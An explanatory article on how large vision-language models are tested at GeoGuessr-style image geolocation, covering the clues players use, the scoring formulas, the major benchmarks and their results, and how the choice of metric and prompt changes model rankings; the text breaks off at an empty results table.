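# Testing the geographic knowledge of large language models with GeoGuessr-style image geolocation

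## The game, the models and the scoring of a guess

Image geolocation means using only what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken. GeoGuessr, an online game that the Swedish developer Anton Wallén released in 2013, made this a pastime and later a competitive sport. The game shows a player a scene from Google Street View, an archive of panoramic photographs that Google shoots mostly from cars, and the player marks a spot on a world map. Closer marks score higher, up to 5,000 points a round. Researchers now give the same task to large language models that accept images, to test their geographic knowledge.

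GeoGuessr has settings for how much of the scene a player may explore. The freest lets players move along the road, for example to look for a sign. "No Move" lets them only turn and zoom, and "No Move, Pan, or Zoom" limits them to a single still picture. Most tests of models resemble this last setting, because the model receives one image and gives one answer.

### The clues

Plonk It's *Beginner's Guide to Geoguessr*, written by and for players, sorts the clues by type. Writing is among the most common clues in towns. Several Asian countries have their own script, but players need to know some accents and special letters to tell apart languages that use the Latin script. Players can also rule out many countries by the side of the road people drive on. They can often infer this even when the road is empty, because traffic signs stand on the same side as the traffic.

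Roadside hardware is the most consistently useful kind of clue, since nearly every Street View scene contains a road. Bollards, the small safety posts at the road's edge, differ subtly between countries. Spain and Germany both use white, wedge-shaped posts with a long front reflector, but the reflector is yellow in Spain. A concrete utility pole with five long, thin holes is typical of Romania. Colombia is the only Latin American country with yellow number plates on private vehicles. Where there are no buildings or signs, players can still use plants and soil. Brazil has some of the reddest soil in the world, while the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico has bright, sandy ground. Açaí palms suggest the Brazilian state of Pará, although they grow throughout the Amazon.

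Few of these clues are conclusive alone (French-style bollards also appear in Senegal), so players combine them. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, located one rural road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu correctly answered Galicia. Experts often work from large regions to smaller ones like this. But in Georgia Tech's lecture *Geolocation*, the computer scientist James Hays points out that the steps can be reordered without breaking the argument, unlike those of a mathematical proof. Each clue gives a set of plausible regions, and the answer tends to lie where the sets overlap.

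Some clues come from how Google photographed a country rather than from the country itself. Google has used several generations of camera, each with its own sharpness and colour, and in Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Japan it mounts the camera lower on the car for privacy reasons. Recent images of Kenya often show Google's vehicle, a grey truck with a snorkel. Plonk It calls these "coverage clues" and notes that a visitor to the country would never see them. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a competitive player, SamPatt, who can sometimes identify a place from the look of the photography alone, with India as the best example. These clues complicate any test that uses Street View, because a model that answers "Kenya" after recognising the snorkel may know nothing about the country itself.

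### From photo matching to general models

Other computer systems attempted the task long before language models did. *IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) compared a new photo with more than 6 million GPS-tagged pictures from the internet and estimated its location from the most similar ones. Carnegie Mellon reported that the method came within 200 km for 16% of more than 200 test photos, up to 30 times better than chance. This kind of matching needs a reference photo from near the scene, and nobody has a collection that covers the planet. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) therefore divided the Earth's surface into cells and trained a neural network to give each cell a probability of containing the photo. For one beach picture, it gave most of the probability to southern California and some to Mexico and the Mediterranean. However, a photo from the edge of a cell can be far from the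 centre, so the estimate can be wrong even when the network picks the right cell. *GeoCLIP* (Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah, 2023) replaced the cells with coordinates. It added a second network to CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. The second network encodes coordinates in the same form as pictures, so the system can compare a picture directly with a list of coordinates and return the best match. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023), which came slightly earlier that year, also built on CLIP but kept the cells. It drew them along administrative borders and gave partial credit in training for cells near the right one. Trained on 100,000 GeoGuessr locations, PIGEON put 40% of its guesses within 25 km of the target and beat a leading professional player. These systems were all built only to locate photos, whereas the general models that followed, such as GPT-4V,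 OpenAI's first version of GPT-4 to accept images, had no special training for the task, and users could just ask them where a photo came from.

A vision-language model, called a "model" from here on, is a large language model that accepts images as well as text. One part of it converts the picture into a series of numerical vectors, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. Developers train such models on enormous collections of text and of images with accompanying text, which contain a lot of geographic information. A holiday snapshot has a caption with the name of the town, an article about number plates mentions that Colombian ones are yellow, and players' guides describe Romanian utility poles at length. A model can therefore plausibly learn to link a kind of pole with the word "Romania" without being deliberately taught to. For any particular model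 this is an inference, because developers rarely publish their training data in full. It is clearer that the models can geolocate images. Hays told Georgia Tech that they are "surprisingly good at geolocation right out of the box". According to his colleague Alan Ritter, OpenAI had described GPT-4V as poor at the task beyond recognising a city or a famous monument, but their group found otherwise.

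Locating a photograph of a road tests world knowledge because the model has to work out which facts are relevant, whereas a quiz question about Spanish bollards already identifies the fact needed. The answer is also easy to check without a human grader, because every scene comes with coordinates. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks in which models explore Street View through software tools, separates "knowing", the world knowledge needed to interpret a view, from "looking", the search for evidence that is not yet in view. A test with one still image removes most of the looking but still requires other skills. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page, which describes a public leaderboard that the developer ccmdi built on GeoGuessr community maps, lists visual recognition, reading signs in various scripts and spatial reasoning among the abilities involved. A wrong answer can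 therefore mean that the model did not know which country uses a type of bollard, or that it did not make out the bollard in the image.

### Prompts

A zero-shot prompt gives the model the image and the question but no solved examples. One from Georgia Tech tells the model that it is a professional GeoGuessr player and asks for the country and city, with a detailed explanation of the evidence. It suggests evidence such as lane markings, soil type, bollards and architecture, but it is still zero-shot because it includes no solved example. GeoBench's basic prompt, also zero-shot, encourages the model to look for clues and then asks for latitude, longitude and country.

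A few-shot prompt shows some solved examples first, for instance several street scenes that each carry the name of their country. Such examples are static if they are the same for every question and dynamic if the tester chooses them to resemble the test image. (The literature on trained systems also uses "zero-shot" for performance on places or categories missing from the training data, which is a separate idea.)

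### Measures of accuracy

Country accuracy is the share of images for which the model names the right country. It is easy to understand but rather coarse, because it ignores distance. If a photo was taken in Spain near the Portuguese border, a guess 10 km away in Portugal counts as wrong. Guessing Vladivostok for a photo of Moscow counts as right, despite an error of more than 6,000 km.

Distance error avoids this problem. It is the distance over the Earth's surface between the guessed and the true coordinates, and the usual way to calculate it is the haversine formula:

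$$d = 2r \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\phi_2-\phi_1}{2} + \cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}}$$

Here $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the two latitudes, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two longitudes, and $r$ is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The formula treats the Earth as a sphere. Mao and colleagues use a slightly flattened Earth instead, which changes distances by less than 0.6%.

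A test yields one distance error per image, and these errors can be summarized by their mean or median. Haas and colleagues mainly use the median, the error that half the guesses fall below. Like most of the field, they also report the share of guesses within each of five distances: 1 km (roughly the right street), 25 km (the right city), 200 km (the right region), 750 km (the right country) and 2,500 km (the right continent). The labels are approximate, since 750 km reaches well beyond the borders of most European countries. On the same 5,000 Street View scenes, PIGEON placed 94.5% of its guesses within 750 km and 92.0% in the correct country.

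These figures mean little unless they are reported with the input the system received. When Haas and colleagues gave a simplified version of PIGEON one image per location instead of four covering the full 360 degrees, its median error rose from 60.8 to 131.1 km and its country accuracy fell from 87.6% to 74.7%.

### The GeoGuessr score

Many studies report the game's own score, which falls exponentially with distance:

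$$S(d) = 5000\, e^{-10d/D}$$

where $d$ is the distance error in kilometres and $D$ describes the size of the map. More exactly, $D$ is the diagonal of the smallest latitude–longitude rectangle that contains the map, and for the world map it is 14,916.862 km.

GeoGuessr does not publish its scoring rule, so outsiders have inferred this formula. Haas and colleagues recorded results from the game and worked back to $5000\,e^{-d/1492.7}$ for the world map. Mao and colleagues take the general version with $D$ from earlier research and players' analyses, and it implies a divisor of 1,491.7. The two versions never differ by much more than one point, which is a good reason to trust the shape of the curve. Epoch AI reports that on GeoBench a guess earns the full 5,000 points if it lies within 25 metres of the true location or within 0.001% of the distance between the two locations farthest apart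 on the map, whichever is larger.

On the world map the formula gives these scores:

| Distance error | Points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |
| 2,000 km | 1,308 |

The score halves about every 1,034 km. It changes little near the target, where finding the right street earns only about 15 points more than landing 5 km away, so an average score is a poor measure of precision within a city. The curve flattens again at very long distances. Mao and colleagues calculate that a guess of New York would earn 313 points if the scene were in San Francisco, 4,129 km away, and 2 points if it were in New Delhi. The score best separates good guesses from bad ones at errors of a few hundred to a few thousand kilometres. Other testers prefer a different curve; the investigative group Bellingcat, for example, uses a logarithmic score.

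The score also depends on the size of the map. A guess that is off by 100 km scores about 4,676 of the 5,000 points on the world map, but only 1,839 on a map of a single country with a $D$ of 1,000 km. Scores from different maps are comparable only if the testers used the same $D$.

One can also turn an average score $\bar S$ back into kilometres, by asking which single distance would have earned it:

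$$\bar d = -\frac{D}{10}\ln\frac{\bar S}{5000}$$

Suppose a model makes three guesses, off by 10, 100 and 5,000 km. They score 4,967, 4,676 and 175 points, an average of 3,272, which corresponds to an error of about 632 km. The mean error is 1,703 km and the median is 100 km. All three distances are correct summaries, but a reader who saw only one could think the model was excellent or hopeless, depending on which it was.

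### Why rankings change with the metric

Put that model, call it A, beside two imaginary rivals. B misses by 300 km every time, and C by 1,500 km every time.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (km) | 10, 100, 5,000 | 300, 300, 300 | 1,500, 1,500, 1,500 |
| Mean error (km) | 1,703 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Median error (km) | 100 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Within 25 km | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Within 750 km | 67% | 100% | 0% |
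| Average score | 3,272 | 4,089 | 1,829 |

A does best on the median and on accuracy within 25 km, while B does best on every other measure. C has a lower mean error than A, even though none of its guesses is near the target, because A's single intercontinental miss outweighs its two good guesses. The size of that miss doesn't affect the median, and it affects the average score only up to a limit, since a guess can lose at most 5,000 points.

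The ranking of real systems also depends on the distance threshold. Haas and colleagues built a second system, PIGEOTTO, for ordinary photographs and compared it with an earlier system, GeoDecoder, on the 237 images of the IM2GPS test set. GeoDecoder placed 50.2% of the images within 25 km, compared with 40.9% for PIGEOTTO. Within 750 km, PIGEOTTO led by 82.3% to 80.0%, a difference of only five or six photographs. Whether a single design choice helps can also depend on the measure. Refining PIGEON's guesses within its map cells raised accuracy within 1 km from 1.3% to 4.8%, but it also slightly increased the mean error, from 251.9 to 255.1 km.

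Missing answers can also reverse a ranking. An abstention, such as a reply of "unknown", has no distance error, so a tester who averages distances has to leave it out or invent a number. Partly for this reason, Mao and colleagues average scores instead and give every missing answer 0 points. In their 42 rounds from GeoGuessr championships, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score, 4,352, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 4,306. Opus 4.7 had the higher median, 4,949 to 4,923. It scored zero in four rounds and Opus 4.8 in two, and with 42 rounds each zero can lower the average by up to 119 points, more than the 46-point gap between the two models. That gap is also well inside the standard error of either average, so the championship rounds don't establish which model is better.

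## Accuracy when a model sees one image and no examples

In the basic test, the model gets one image and a question about where it was taken, and the tester marks its reply against the known location. The model gets no solved examples and cannot look around or search the web. Two careful testers can still get very different scores from the same model, because every step from choosing the places to marking the replies affects how hard the test is.

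### Building the test

*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,602 Google Street View images from 1,563 cities in 88 countries. The researchers drew up to 200 cities from every continent and population class. For each city, they requested an image at a random point within 10 km, and they dropped the city after five failed attempts. The sample has few images from China, Russia and Africa, where Google's coverage is thin. It also has little remote countryside, since every point lies near a city of at least 50,000 people.

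Accuracy also depends on how many test images come from each country. Jay and colleagues made a smaller set of 319 images by sampling from each country, and the models did worse on it. GPT-4o named the right country for 82.6% of the full set but 76.4% of the smaller one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 60.5%. This is probably because the smaller set gives more weight to countries that are rare in the models' training data.

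A Street View panorama covers a full circle, so the tester must also choose which part to show. Jay and colleagues kept the camera level, set the field of view to 90 degrees and picked the compass direction at random. A random direction makes the test harder, because the camera may face something with few clues, such as a hedge. Photos from the public are already framed, so testers can only filter them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, kept good-quality street photos without glare or reflections, then removed by hand those with no signs or clear clues. This last step removed only 26 of 6,178 images, so it probably didn't make the test much easier.

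The studies also used different prompts. Jay and colleagues told each model to act as a competitive GeoGuessr player, describe the clues it could see, and finish with a country, a city and coordinates. Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and included one worked answer, for the Empire State Building. This technically makes their prompt few-shot, but the example has no picture, so it mostly shows the model how to format its answer.

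The format of the replies matters because a program has to read thousands of them. Testers usually ask for JSON, a text format with named fields such as "country" and "latitude". In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?*, Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues (2026) asked for five countries in order of likelihood and counted a reply that broke the format as wrong. Testers also set the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Bharadwaj and colleagues removed the randomness, so a model always gives the same answer to the same image. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, at which a second run would give somewhat different results.

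Finally, the program compares the reply with the true location. This is simple for coordinates but not for names. Bharadwaj and colleagues ignored capitalization but otherwise required the exact label, so their program would reject "USA" if the label were "United States". City names are even harder to score because suburbs and neighbouring towns have their own names. On Li and colleagues' street photos, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of 4.2 km but named the right city only 44.1% of the time. Some guesses within 4.2 km of the camera must therefore have counted as the wrong city.

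### Free answers, lists and multiple choice

A tester who only wants the country can ask an open question, supply a list of every country in the dataset, or offer a few options. Random guessing scores highest on multiple choice, the format the EarthWhere benchmark uses. A random guess is right 25% of the time with four options, compared with 0.8% with a list of 124 countries. The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends mostly on the wrong options, so Spain is much harder to pick out beside Portugal than beside Mongolia.

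Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether a full list also helps, as one would expect, since it rules out misspelt names and countries that do not appear in the test. They used nine small open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and three large datasets. GeoGuessr-50k consists of 49,997 screenshots from the game, covering 124 countries. CityGuessr68k contains one frame from each of 68,269 YouTube videos, filmed in 166 cities in 91 countries. They also took 50,000 images, covering 219 countries and territories, from OpenStreetView-5M, a collection of street photos uploaded to the platform Mapillary.

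The table gives country accuracy for six of the models, first with a free answer and then with the list.

| Model | GeoGuessr-50k | CityGuessr68k | OpenStreetView-5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 73.9% / 61.4% | 64.6% / 61.1% | 46.5% / 29.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 74.8% / 74.7% | 65.8% / 70.5% | 45.5% / 42.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.3% / 70.6% | 65.3% / 70.5% | 41.8% / 42.4% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 36.3% / 3.3% | 45.0% / 29.9% | 30.3% / 16.1% |
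| InternVL2.5-8B | 65.0% / 52.1% | 57.2% / 53.7% | 36.3% / 26.2% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 35.8% / 31.1% | 36.7% / 27.1% | 19.2% / 3.9% |

The list made most of the models less accurate. Only the two larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family gained from it on any dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the drop on OpenStreetView-5M to its wide spread of countries and many rural scenes, but the rural scenes cannot be the reason because the images were the same with and without the list. A more plausible explanation is that small models perform badly when the prompt contains 219 names. Bharadwaj and colleagues also noticed that accuracy changed with the order of the names, which has nothing to do with geography. For InternVL2.5-1B on GeoGuessr-50k, the right country was among the five answers 36.2% of the time but came first only 3.3% of the time.

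When answering freely, the 8B Qwen model scored 7.5 percentage points below the 4B model on GeoGuessr-50k, a gap far too large to be chance with nearly 50,000 images. Both models use the same image encoder, so Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger model's language component. When the models were given the list, the gap shrank to 4.1 points on GeoGuessr-50k and disappeared on CityGuessr68k, so part of the 8B model's deficit seems to come from how it writes its answers rather than from weaker geographic knowledge. In the InternVL2.5 family, larger models did better, as is usual, scoring 36.3%, 56.0% and 65.0% on GeoGuessr-50k for the 1B, 4B and 8B versions.

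### From the right country to the right city

Larger commercial models were already better than this at naming countries in early 2025, when Jay and colleagues published results for 16 models. Some of those results are below, with the scores of eight volunteers who had little or no experience of the game.

| | Country accuracy | City accuracy | Median error (km) | Mean error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
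| o1 | 84.5% | 14.2% | 183 | 681 |
| GPT-4o | 82.6% | 12.0% | 216 | 877 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.5% | 9.0% | 287 | 783 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72.5% | 6.9% | 475 | 1,711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.5% | 10.2% | 382 | 1,450 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 36.8% | 2.6% | 712 | 2,587 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 20.7% | 0.4% | 3,512 | 5,194 |
| Volunteers | – | – | 3,737 | 5,828 |

Four models had a median error under 300 km: the top three here and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their mean errors were much higher because a few guesses were thousands of kilometres off. The best models usually named the right country, but even o1 named the right city for only one image in seven. Beating the volunteers, who included some of the researchers, is weak evidence that a model would beat skilled players. Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku have exactly the same country accuracy, city accuracy and median error, which looks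 like a mistake, so it is best to ignore both models' results.

Li and colleagues tested ten models later that year on IMAGEO-Bench. Its main set has 6,152 street photos from 396 cities in 123 countries. A second set has 2,929 photos from every US state, which Google Maps users uploaded for hotels, restaurants, parks and other places. Eight of the ten models are shown here.

| Model | Country, world streets | City, world streets | Median error (km), world streets | City, US places | State, US places |
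|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 44.1% | 4.2 | 26.4% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.2% | 41.7% | 6.0 | 19.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 39.6% | 10.5 | 20.7% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 88.7% | 42.0% | 8.2 | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6% | 38.1% | 3.5 | 16.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74.5% | 30.7% | 68.8 | 8.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 25.7% | 127.0 | 9.1% | 24.8% |
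| Llama 3.2 90B | 66.9% | 26.3% | 15.7 | 11.6% | 24.0% |

The errors in the distance column may not be comparable across models. Llama 3.2 90B got the country wrong for a third of the street photos, yet its mean error was only 383 km, lower than that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which named the country correctly more often. This is probably because the distances cover only replies with usable coordinates, so a model that gave no coordinates for the hard images would look more precise than it is. This may also explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro has the lowest median error of the ten models but only the sixth-best country accuracy.

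The American photos were harder for every model. Nearly a fifth of them show interiors, and many of the rest show the front of a single building. The third set in IMAGEO-Bench contains 220 photos that the researchers took themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 97.0% of these, with a median error of 0.7 km.

### Leaderboards and newer models

Public leaderboards such as GeoBench add new models as companies release them, whereas academic papers test a fixed group of models once. GeoBench draws its images from five player-made GeoGuessr maps. Two are general ("A Community World" and "A Varied World"), one is urban, one is rural, and one consists of users' own photos instead of Street View scenes. The temperature is set to 0.4 for models that allow it. The developer, ccmdi, has published the code, which can draw a new set of any size from any GeoGuessr map. According to Epoch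 AI, most models answered 100 images per map, but some of the more expensive ones answered as few as 20. With 20 images, a single lucky guess adds five percentage points to country accuracy, so a small lead is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

*GeoGuessBench*, a separate leaderboard with a confusingly similar name, covers 15 models. In March 2026 its top entries were as follows.

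| Model | Average GeoGuessr score | Country accuracy | Mean error (km) | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4,771 | 95% | 134 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,757 | 94% | 121 | 94% |
| o3 | 4,671 | 93% | 143 | 69% |
| o4-mini | 4,659 | 85% | 166 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,514 | 90% | 371 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4,497 | 88% | 446 | 97% |

The two Gemini 3 models are nearly tied. They differ in accuracy by one correct country out of 100, and the smaller model has the lower mean error. OpenAI's o4-mini identified fewer countries correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored higher because its misses were closer to the target. The confidence column compares each model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported complete confidence but got one country in ten wrong, while o3 was right far more often than its stated confidence implied.

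*GeoGuessBench* is advertised as having 100 photos but ranks the models over 73 locations. Its 15 models have made 1,360 predictions, fewer than the 1,500 that complete runs on 100 photos would give, so some of them may have answered different photos. Still, a country accuracy above 90% agrees with what Li and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a much larger set. Companies have released stronger general models since March, so these scores probably understate what the best current ones can do. Larger samples, such as the 6,000 photos in Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* test, would help to tell them apart.

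### Five guesses with a movable camera

A human player can turn around when the first view shows little more than a hedge. Jay and colleagues let models do the same by running them as agents, which could use a software tool over several steps. The agent first guessed from one image. It then chose a new compass direction and camera tilt, received another picture from the same spot, and guessed again with access to all the pictures so far. It repeated this until it had made five guesses, and it could not move along the road. The test used the smaller set of 319 images.

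| | Median error (km), first → fifth guess | Mean error (km), first → fifth guess | Country accuracy, first → fifth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 226 → 140 | 861 → 619 | 76.4% → 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 394 → 255 | 1,378 → 995 | 60.5% → 68.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 444 → 434 | 1,528 → 1,309 | 70.9% → 72.9% |

The mean error of the two larger models fell by about 28%. Jay and colleagues report 30.6% for Claude, but the distances they list give 27.8%. GPT-4o did best on its fourth guess, with a median error of 127 km, and then got slightly worse. GPT-4o mini improved a little on its second guess and hardly changed after that, possibly because it could not use the extra pictures.

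Some of the improvement may not come from the new views. Each new picture also gave the model another chance to reconsider its guess, and the experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered the same picture five times. GPT-4o's country accuracy rose by only about two points, so the extra steps mostly helped it place guesses better within a country or avoid its largest errors.

In another version, GPT-4o received the top ten results of a Google Lens reverse image search before its second guess. Its country accuracy fell from 80.4% to 3.7%, which Jay and colleagues attribute to irrelevant search results. But the median error after the search was 368 km, and it is hard to see how half of the guesses could be within that distance while fewer than 4% were in the right country. A fault in how the model filled in the country field, or in how the program read it, seems at least as likely.

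### Which pictures are easier

Nearly all the small models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested did better on urban scenes than on rural ones. The researchers had three programs label each image as urban or rural and averaged the results. On GeoGuessr-50k, Qwen3-VL-4B was right for 83.8% of urban scenes and 68.5% of rural ones. The gap was wider on CityGuessr68k (68.8% and 41.5%) and narrower on OpenStreetView-5M (51.3% and 44.8%). The OpenStreetView-5M comparison is the least certain, because the three programs often disagreed about which of its images were urban.

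Li and colleagues looked for the same kind of pattern with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature of an image contributes to the result. Each model had to describe the picture before answering. It stated whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, whether it showed a street, a building or scenery, whether it was urban, suburban, rural or natural, and whether it contained a landmark. The regression then estimated the chance of naming the right city:

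$$P(\text{right city}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n)}}$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the image has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, each $w$ is the weight of a feature, and $b$ is a constant. A positive weight means the feature is associated with success. For almost all the models, landmarks and urban, outdoor and street-level scenes had positive weights, while rural, natural and indoor scenes had negative ones.

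These weights describe a correlation that is slightly circular, because each model labels the landmarks itself and is more likely to call a tower a landmark if it already recognises the tower. The labels can also be uninformative. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a landmark in 99.67% of images, compared with 41.77% for the other models, and its landmark weight was close to zero or negative. Urban images with a landmark do have an advantage, but these features leave out most of what makes one picture easier than another. When a second regression used them to predict the distance error (on a logarithmic scale), they explained at most 17% of the variation between street photos.

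Some of the difficulty comes from geography. In the American photos, the models guessed latitude fairly well, but their longitude guesses clustered in the middle of the country. Li and colleagues suggest that vegetation, climate and the angle of the sun indicate latitude, whereas few visible features change steadily from east to west. Country accuracy also depends on how many countries share a landscape. On OpenStreetView-5M, the best model named the right country for 76.8% of scenes with northern conifer forest but only 20.5% of tropical scenes. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that dozens of similar-looking countries lie in the tropics, while only a few have northern forest. Other factors must also matter, since the best result for northern forest on GeoGuessr-50k was only 52.1%.

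Accuracy also varies between regions. On the world street photos, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always named the correct country for images from North America, Russia and Australia, while Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy was often below 60%. Li and colleagues calculated these figures only for countries with more than 20 images. More than half of the set comes from Europe and 148 images are from Africa, so at most seven African countries could have met that threshold.

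### How wrong the wrong answers are

Country accuracy counts every wrong country the same, so Bharadwaj and colleagues used two more measures to separate sensible mistakes from random ones. Both are calculated only on images the model got wrong.

The simpler measure counts the borders between the guessed country and the correct one, so answering Portugal for a scene in Spain is an error of one hop. Islands count as neighbours of the nearest country. On GeoGuessr-50k, 42.4% of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors were one hop away and 47.8% were three or more. For LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, one of the weakest models, the figures were 8.5% and 90.5%. Better models therefore tended to miss by fewer hops. Hops are a crude measure of distance, though, since Norway and North Korea are only two hops apart because both border Russia.

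The second measure, called the Geographic Error Reasonableness (GER) score, asks whether the picture really looks like the country that the model named. A separate program, such as CLIP, finds the five images in the dataset that most resemble the test image. Let $c$ be the number of those five that come from the country in the model's wrong answer. The weak version of the score is

$$\text{GER-Weak} = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers with } c \geq 1}{\text{number of wrong answers}}$$

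and the strong version requires $c \geq 2$. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B answered Singapore for a scene in Malaysia. All five of the most similar images came from Singapore, so $c$ was 5 and the mistake was understandable. For another Malaysian scene it answered Brazil, and none of the five came from there.

On GeoGuessr-50k, 44.4% of this model's errors passed the weak test and 25.9% passed the strong one. For LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, the figures were 10.7% and 5.7%. These percentages are more useful for comparing models on the same dataset than for comparing results across datasets. On CityGuessr68k, the best score on the weak test was only 8.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to countries being harder to tell apart in that dataset. Another likely cause is that the dataset has about 400 videos per city, so the five images most similar to a street in Lima may all show other streets in Lima,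 and none would come from the wrong country the model named. GeoGuessr-50k can bias the score upward, because about a fifth of its images come from the United States. When a model wrongly answers "United States", there is a good chance that at least one of the five images is American.

### What a one-image score can show

IMAGEO-Bench includes three of the models that Jay and colleagues tested, so comparing the results can show how much a score depends on the pictures.

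| Model | Country accuracy, Jay and colleagues | Country accuracy, Li and colleagues | Median error (km), Jay and colleagues | Median error (km), Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.5% | 82.6% | 287 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 51.2% | 66.7% | 891 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 36.8% | 66.9% | 712 | 15.7 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro named countries about equally well in both tests, but its median error was roughly 80 times smaller in the second. Better geographic knowledge is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. The second test used photos from city streets instead of random points up to 10 km from a city, and it probably left missing coordinates out of the distance calculations. Its street photos were also already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each factor contributed. A claim such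 as "this model can locate a photo to within 4 km" is therefore meaningless unless it names the dataset.

Qwen3-VL-4B identified 74.8% of the pictures in GeoGuessr-50k correctly with no examples and no special training. Answering "United States" every time would be right about 20% of the time, so the model was not guessing blindly. It must have learned links between how places look and their names.

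A low score is harder to interpret. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave InternVL2.5-1B extra training on 12,116 labelled images from 20 countries, and its accuracy on new images from those countries rose from 40.4% to 79.4%. The images therefore contained enough information for the higher score. Accuracy rose more for rural scenes (46 points) than for urban ones (26 points), which Bharadwaj and colleagues take as a sign that the model's earlier training had included too few rural images. That is plausible, but the extra training may also have taught the model to use information it had already learned, or just to answer in the right format.

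A correct answer also doesn't show whether the model relied on the landscape, a shop sign or Google's Street View car. Jay and colleagues found that GPT-4o's errors and the volunteers' errors had a correlation of only 0.196, so a picture that was hard for people was often easy for the model, and the reverse. A person's sense of which pictures are difficult is therefore a poor guide to the model's errors, although the volunteers were beginners and experts might resemble the model more closely.

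## Few-shot prompts: labelled example images before the question

A tester can also show the model several photographs labelled with their countries before asking about a new one. These examples can raise the score in two ways. They may show the model what kind of answer the tester wants, but the model still has to work out the country itself. Or one of them may come from the same country as the test image, so that the prompt contains the right answer and the model only has to pick it from the labels.

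*LLMGeo* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on few-shot prompts. Its scores are mostly of historical interest because the models are long out of date, but the test's design would make results from newer models just as hard to interpret.

### The LLMGeo test

The test set has 1,000 Street View images from 82 countries, and the task is only to name the country each image shows. The camera was level and pointed north, east, south or west, with 250 images for each direction. Most of the images show fields, trees or water and hardly any buildings, so the test is probably harder than tests that focus on cities. Large countries were more likely to be selected. The most common one accounts for 121 images, so a program that always named it would score 12.1%.

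Wang and colleagues wrote seven prompts:

- Basic asks for the country. Models often replied "unknown" when the image was hard.
- Must insists on a country for every image.
- Tips adds general advice, such as to consider the position of the sun and any number plates.
- Static five-shot first shows five fixed images labelled with their countries.
- Dynamic five-shot shows the five labelled images that look most like the test image.
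- The last two prompts repeat the static and dynamic designs with the five examples in random order.

The dynamic examples come from a separate set of 2,418 labelled images, which includes at least two from every country in the test. CLIP, the picture-and-caption network that GeoCLIP and PIGEON also use, turns each image into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of the test image and $f(t_i)$ is the embedding of labelled image $i$, the program calculates

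$$d_i = \lVert f(x) - f(t_i) \rVert$$

for every labelled image and keeps the five with the smallest distances, the "nearest neighbours". For an imaginary test image of a gravel road in Botswana, the finished prompt might contain:

1. a gravel road through dry scrub, labelled "South Africa"
2. a sandy track beside a wire fence, labelled "Botswana"
3. a straight road across a plain, labelled "Australia"
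4. a gravel road below low hills, labelled "Namibia"
5. a dirt road with thorn trees, labelled "Botswana"
6. the test image, with the question of which country it shows

Someone who knew nothing about southern Africa could get this right by choosing the label that appears twice. Even without a language model, copying the label of the nearest neighbour gives the right country for 31.3% of the test images, and at least one of the five neighbours has the right label for 58.6%.

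### Results

The table shows country accuracy for the models with the more informative results. BLIP-2 cannot take several images at once, and Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-4V with example images.

| Model | Basic | Must | Tips | Static | Dynamic | Static, shuffled | Dynamic, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
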